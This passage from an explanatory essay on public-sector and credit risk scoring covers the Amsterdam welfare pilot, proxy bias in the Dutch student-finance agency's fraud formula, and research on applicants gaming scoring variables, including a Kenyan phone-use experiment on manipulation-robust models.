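Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating, but he wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised by the result, since the council had opposed the pilot partly because of the risk of discrimination. De Zwart thought the city had used every tool of responsible AI on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that governments can legitimately use data on past behavior to judge what people will do.

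Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that stopping the pilot returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had itself found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. They have a point about bias, since the pilot is fairly weak evidence that the model was biased. But the model had also failed to reduce investigations, so the city had little to gain from keeping it as it was.

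### Three variables at the student-finance agency

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used an even shorter list of variables. It paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents, and some students claimed it while living at home. From 2012 to 2023, a simple formula gave higher risk scores to younger students, vocational students and those registered close to their parents. Staff then used the ranked list to choose whom to investigate. No AI was involved. DUO and its partners had settled on the variables around 2010 from experience and "common sense", according to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a review that DUO commissioned from the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit.

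The variables had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings. Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO that the variables might be biased. But two lawyers and a student had complained to DUO about the checks themselves, saying they suspected ethnic profiling, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*.

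In 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked only whether the formula discriminated directly. The formula passed because it contained no protected attribute of that kind. When journalists raised the issue in 2023, DUO again answered that the algorithm did not consider ethnicity or nationality, as a minister reported in Rijksoverheid's *Brief over de disproportionele vertegenwoordiging van studenten met een migratieachtergrond in fraudecontroles* (2023). The journalists had started from outcomes. Lawyers told them that 367 of the 376 students they had represented in these cases had a migration background.

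DUO held no data on migration background, so Algorithm Audit could not measure the link in its first review. In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by country of birth and origin for groups of students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports the results for the 248,650 students who received the grant in early 2014:

| Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
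|---|---|
| All | 22% |
| Lowest levels of vocational education | 63% |
| University | 13% |
| Registered 50–500 km from their parents | 11% |
| Aged 25–50 | 43% |

Among students registered within a kilometer of their parents, but not at the same address, the share was over 40%. Type of education and distance from parents were therefore each strong proxies on their own. Age, by contrast, slightly protected students with a non-European background, because they tended to be older and younger students received extra points. A reviewer who flagged age because it was the only legally protected attribute on the list would have flagged the variable that didn't harm this group.

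These students were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high risk score, 6.2 times as likely to be picked by staff for a check, and 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found nothing wrong. By 2019 the formula no longer gave them high scores more often, partly because many had parents whose address was unknown, but staff still picked them 3.6 times as often. Human selection thus made the bias worse. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials and points to work instructions as a possible cause. Staff were instructed to look for students living near their parents, a factor already included in the score, and not to visit student housing.

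Type of education may not have helped predict misuse. Algorithm Audit found no consistent link between misuse and either type of education or age in random checks of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, though some distances did predict misuse. But only about 4% of those students had misused the grant, roughly 14 people in 2014 and 11 in 2017, so the samples could easily have missed a real link.

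Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that the government apologized in March 2024, before the national statistics arrived, and later announced €61 million in compensation. They also tested software that searches for groups with unusually high risk scores without using data on origin. The software picked out a cluster with many vocational students who lived near their parents, but someone would still have had to recognize who those students were.

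### Reading the list and testing the model

Algorithm Audit found no sign that anyone at DUO had considered whether the variables were proxies for migration background, so the case doesn't show that people can't recognize such proxies. A Dutch official who was asked might well have guessed that vocational students more often have a migration background. But each variable had a plausible connection to the grant, so nobody would have seen a reason to ask from its name alone.

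Amsterdam's reviewers looked for proxies and removed the best-known one, the postal code, but the 15 remaining variables still separated Dutch from non-Dutch applicants. This is evidence that careful reviewers can miss proxies. Nobody has published a verdict on each variable, so the reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate can't be calculated.

In both cases, people found the disparity by counting whom the system affected. Amsterdam's test on past applications revealed the first bias without harming applicants, but the reversal appeared only when the city used the model on people it could harm. A pilot also can't reveal a disparity that nobody measures, as the city's results for parents show.

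In June 2026 a Dutch state commission cited DUO in recommending that public bodies stop data-driven profiling, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. That would remove formulas like DUO's, but not the selection by staff, which added most to the bias there. Counting outcomes by origin can expose bias from either source, if someone has the data. The DUO records that revealed the pattern were ten years old when Statistics Netherlands matched them to students' origins.

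## Variables that applicants can change to suit the model

Because DUO's variables were public, a student who claimed the larger grant while living at home could have lowered their risk score by registering at a friend's address in a distant town. Students could therefore manipulate the variable for distance from parents, which was also a proxy.

### How a good predictor stops working

A hypothetical lender finds that applicants who type their names without capital letters default more often. Of its 1,000 past borrowers, 100 defaulted. Among those who repaid, 90% had used capitals, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. The lender starts rejecting applicants who type their names in lower case, and applicants find out.

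| | Default rate with capitals | Default rate in lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows | 40 of 850 (4.7%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Future defaulters switch more readily | 90 of 945 (9.5%) | 10 of 55 (18%) |
| Reliable borrowers switch more readily | 50 of 950 (5.3%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |

In the middle row, 50 of the 60 future defaulters and 45 of the 90 reliable borrowers who typed in lower case switch to capitals. People who use capitals now default almost as often as applicants in general, and the lender turns away only 10 future defaulters instead of 60.

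In the bottom row, all 90 reliable borrowers switch but only 10 of the future defaulters do, so the variable becomes more useful. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, explain that this can happen when the people a lender wants also find it easiest to adapt. A reviewer therefore has to predict whether applicants will change their behavior and which ones will. Records from before the rule existed don't contain this information, so a system that selects variables by past accuracy would keep this one.

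People have manipulated the data that public programs use. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research on a Colombian program whose eligibility formula became known to local officials. The manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the country's health and social security budget. In Indonesia, after a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning one by 16% in a later survey.

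### Ten facts from a visit to a web shop

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. They counted a customer as having defaulted if the shop passed the bill to a debt collector after three reminders. The shop recorded ten facts that customers revealed just by visiting and registering, such as their device, their email provider and whether they had come through an advertisement.

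Among customers with a credit score, 0.94% defaulted, but the rate varied widely:

| Variable | Lower-risk customers | Higher-risk customers |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop computer: 0.74% | Mobile phone: 2.14% |
| Operating system | iOS (Apple): 1.07% | Android: 1.79% |
| Email provider | T-Online: 0.51% | Yahoo: 1.96% |
| Route to the shop | Price comparison or similar site: 0.64% | Paid advertisement: 1.11% |

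About 1% of customers mistyped their email address, and 5.09% of those customers defaulted. Customers who typed their name and address entirely in lower case defaulted more than twice as often as those who used capitals.

Together the ten web variables predicted default slightly better than the credit bureau's score, with an AUC of 0.696 against 0.683. Using both raised the AUC to 0.736, because the web variables and the credit score were only weakly correlated. The web variables also predicted default about as well for customers without a credit score as for those with one.

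Many of these variables are easy to change. Berg and colleagues separated the ones that cost money to change, such as an expensive phone or a paid email account, from the ones that don't, such as the route a customer takes to the shop. Some of the free changes require self-discipline, such as never clicking on advertisements. The variables that were free to change had an AUC of 0.672 by themselves, compared with 0.610 for the others, so a reviewer who removed every variable that customers could change for free would have removed the more predictive part of the data.

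The researchers tested for gaming by fitting a model to the first five months of purchases and checking its predictions on the last five. It predicted about as well as before. This is weak evidence that the variables resist gaming, because customers probably didn't know that the shop was scoring their typing, and they could gain only the right to pay later.

Several of the variables also track income. Berg and colleagues cite research showing that owning an Apple mobile device is one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners. Customers of T-Online, which sells internet and telephone packages, tend to be richer and older. When the researchers added age, sex, region and details of the purchase to their model, most weights on the web variables barely changed, though T-Online's shrank by about a quarter. Age and sex therefore explain little of the variables' predictive power.

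This check did not cover ethnic origin or disability. People who are dyslexic or typing in a second language may make more mistakes in an email address, but a reviewer might approve the variable as a measure of carelessness.

### Paying people in Nairobi to change their phone use

In Kenya, many lenders decide on small loans by analyzing how applicants use their phones. Björkegren and Grissen (2017) found that phone records could predict repayment. The 20% of borrowers who looked riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the 20% who looked safest. But borrowers have a reason to learn what lenders reward. One fraudster spent months testing a lender's system with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

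Björkegren and colleagues tried to measure such behavior and design a model that could withstand it. In 2019, they recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi and installed an app on their phones that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people weekly according to changing rules.

In some weeks, participants received the same amount whatever they did, which showed their usual behavior. In other weeks, the app paid them for a single behavior, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behavior and the amount at random.

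In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as a certain type of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned each person either an ordinary model or one built to withstand gaming. They also randomly chose who would see the formula and a calculator showing how each behavior affected the payment. Everyone else learned only what the app was designed to predict.

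### From a reward to a cost

The single-behavior weeks provided the estimates of how hard each behavior was to change. The researchers assumed that every additional call or text takes more effort than the last, so people stop when the effort outweighs the reward. This gives a simple relationship:

Rewarded behavior = usual behavior + (reward per unit / cost of changing)

If a reward of 1 cent per call leads to 2 more calls a week, the cost is 0.5. The estimated costs imply these responses to a reward of 1 cent:

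| Behavior | Estimated cost | Extra per week |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |

Individual estimates were imprecise, but there was strong evidence that people responded to the rewards as a group. The costs are also hard to compare across units. An extra second of average call length was estimated to be far more costly than an extra text, but the two are not equivalent amounts of change.

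People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier, but observable traits like this did not explain most of the variation. People near the top of the range found it twice as easy as people near the bottom.

### Discounting a variable by its cost

An ordinary model chooses the weight on each variable to make its average squared error as small as possible, on the assumption that behavior will stay the same. With one variable, and leaving out the constant, the error is:

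(target − weight × usual behavior)²

The robust model replaces usual behavior with the behavior it expects once people respond to the weight:

(target − weight × (usual behavior + weight / cost))²

The variable's weight appears twice because it is also the applicant's reward for changing the variable, so doubling the weight doubles the incentive. If everyone changed the variable by the same amount, the model could subtract that amount. The damage comes from differences in how easily applicants can adapt, which the model can treat as differences in what it is meant to measure.

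In a simplified case, usual behavior equals the target exactly and has a variance of 1. Ease of adapting also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the target. The average error is then:

(1 − weight)² + weight⁴ / cost²

An ordinary model would use a weight of 1. If the cost is 10, the best weight is 0.98, so the variable hardly needs discounting. If the cost is 1, the best weight is 0.59, which cuts the error from 1.00 to 0.29 once applicants respond. But on past data, a weight of 0.59 has an error of 0.17 and a weight of 1 has none, so anyone who used that data to compare the two models would choose the wrong one.

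Companies often keep the formula secret and retrain the model when it starts to fail. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three variables, setting how hard each was to change so that gaming would be very damaging. The ordinary model's error rose from 0.25 in the training data to about 4,200 when people changed their behavior in response. Retraining made the model swing between two bad formulas, because people abandoned one behavior for another each time. The robust model's error was about 7 both before and after people responded.

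### Results against an ordinary model

The real experiment produced a much smaller difference. The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had classified them perfectly, combined across all the characteristics it tried to guess.

| Condition | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behavior | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
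| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The ordinary model was slightly better on people's usual behavior, but the robust model's error was 11% lower when participants could see the formula (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.495).

The ordinary model's formula for income gave positive weight to making calls and receiving texts, and negative weight to sending texts. The robust model kept most of the weight on calls, cut the negative weight on sending texts by almost three-quarters, and replaced texts received with texts in the evening, which people found somewhat harder to change.

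The experiment probably overstates the benefit for a typical model. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in an appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favored characteristics for which the two models gave clearly different formulas. These tend to be the cases most sensitive to gaming. Phone use was also a poor predictor of income to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation. The average payment was close to the typical digital loan in Kenya at the time ($4.80), but a mortgage applicant would have far more reason to change their behavior.

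### Can people guess which variables are easy to change?

Researchers tested whether people could predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. They asked 13 experts, in fields such as development economics and machine learning, and 158 online workers. In one question, they told participants that a typical person sends 55 texts a week, then asked how many that person would send if paid 2 cents per text.

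The correlation between the costs implied by these answers and the measured costs was only 0.30. Respondents correctly expected sending texts to be easier than making calls. But their answers implied that receiving more texts would be about as hard as making more calls, while in the experiment it was almost as easy as sending more texts, presumably because people can ask their friends to text them. The comparison is rough because anyone who predicted no response at all greatly raised the average implied cost.

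Even poor guesses may be useful. In a simulation, a robust model that used the guessed costs achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income but none for intelligence.

The 2026 appendix combines the experts' answers with the online workers', so it doesn't show whether expertise helped. The respondents also estimated reactions to a stated reward, whereas a reviewer at a bank would have to pick the gameable variables out of a long list. The survey gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for that task.

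Deleting the variables that look easy to change makes a model harder to game but also removes useful information, as Björkegren and colleagues found when they simulated models limited to the behaviors that were hardest to change. In extreme cases, such a model can have no predictive variables left.

### Faking, improving and being able to afford either

Adapting to a model isn't always gaming. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives applicants three options: report the truth at no cost, misreport at a low cost, or really improve at a high cost. If approval is worth 100 to an applicant, faking costs 10 and improving costs 60, the applicant gains 90 by faking and 40 by improving. Improving becomes the better choice only if the lender catches more than half of the fakers:

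Gain from faking if the lender catches half: 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

A variable's name may not reveal whether it will encourage applicants to become better credit risks or only to look like them. A customer who stops buying furniture on impulse at 3 a.m. may become a better risk. A customer who still buys on impulse but waits until noon to order does not, and the shop records the same change for both. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people gave qualifying for larger loans as one of their main reasons for saving in digital accounts. Savings that stay in the account can help them repay a loan, but money borrowed from a cousin and deposited for a week can't.

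Both kinds of change are easier for some people than for others. A new phone takes money, and decoding a formula takes time and skill. Gaming can therefore turn a harmless variable into a proxy. In an invented example, a lender approves anyone who has a certain signal, which half of group A and half of group B have. After the lender publishes the rule, 60% of those without the signal acquire it in group A, but only 20% in group B.

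Group A: 50% + 0.6 × 50% = 80%

Group B: 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 60%

Adverse impact ratio: 60 / 80 = 0.75

Before publication the ratio was 1, and every statistical test of the variable would have found it unrelated to group membership.

### Publishing the variables

Disclosure can help outsiders find proxies, as Amoco's letter did for Cherry and Upstart's publicity did for its critics. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. But the more precisely applicants know a formula, the better they can exploit it.

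In the Kenyan experiment, disclosing the ordinary model's formula increased its error by 23%, while disclosing the robust model's formula increased its error by about 11%. Moving from a secret ordinary model to a disclosed robust one would have increased error by 9.3%. In other settings, the increase in error will depend on how much people stand to gain and how easily they can adapt.

Keeping the formula secret reduced gaming in the short run. Participants who knew only what the app was predicting moved in the rewarded direction for 39% of the behaviors that counted, compared with 75% for those who saw the formula. But the participants who hadn't seen it had a week to work it out, while the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months.

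Participants saw either the exact formula or nothing about it, but a lender could publish the list of variables without their weights. Outsiders could then suspect that a women's college or a ZIP code was a proxy, while applicants would have to guess whether each variable helped or hurt them. Some would be easy to guess, such as typing errors, and the experiment did not test how much a list without weights would help applicants. A lender could also give the full formula to an independent monitor, who could check for proxies without telling applicants how to adapt. Rejected applicants would then depend on the monitor to notice what Cherry noticed for herself.
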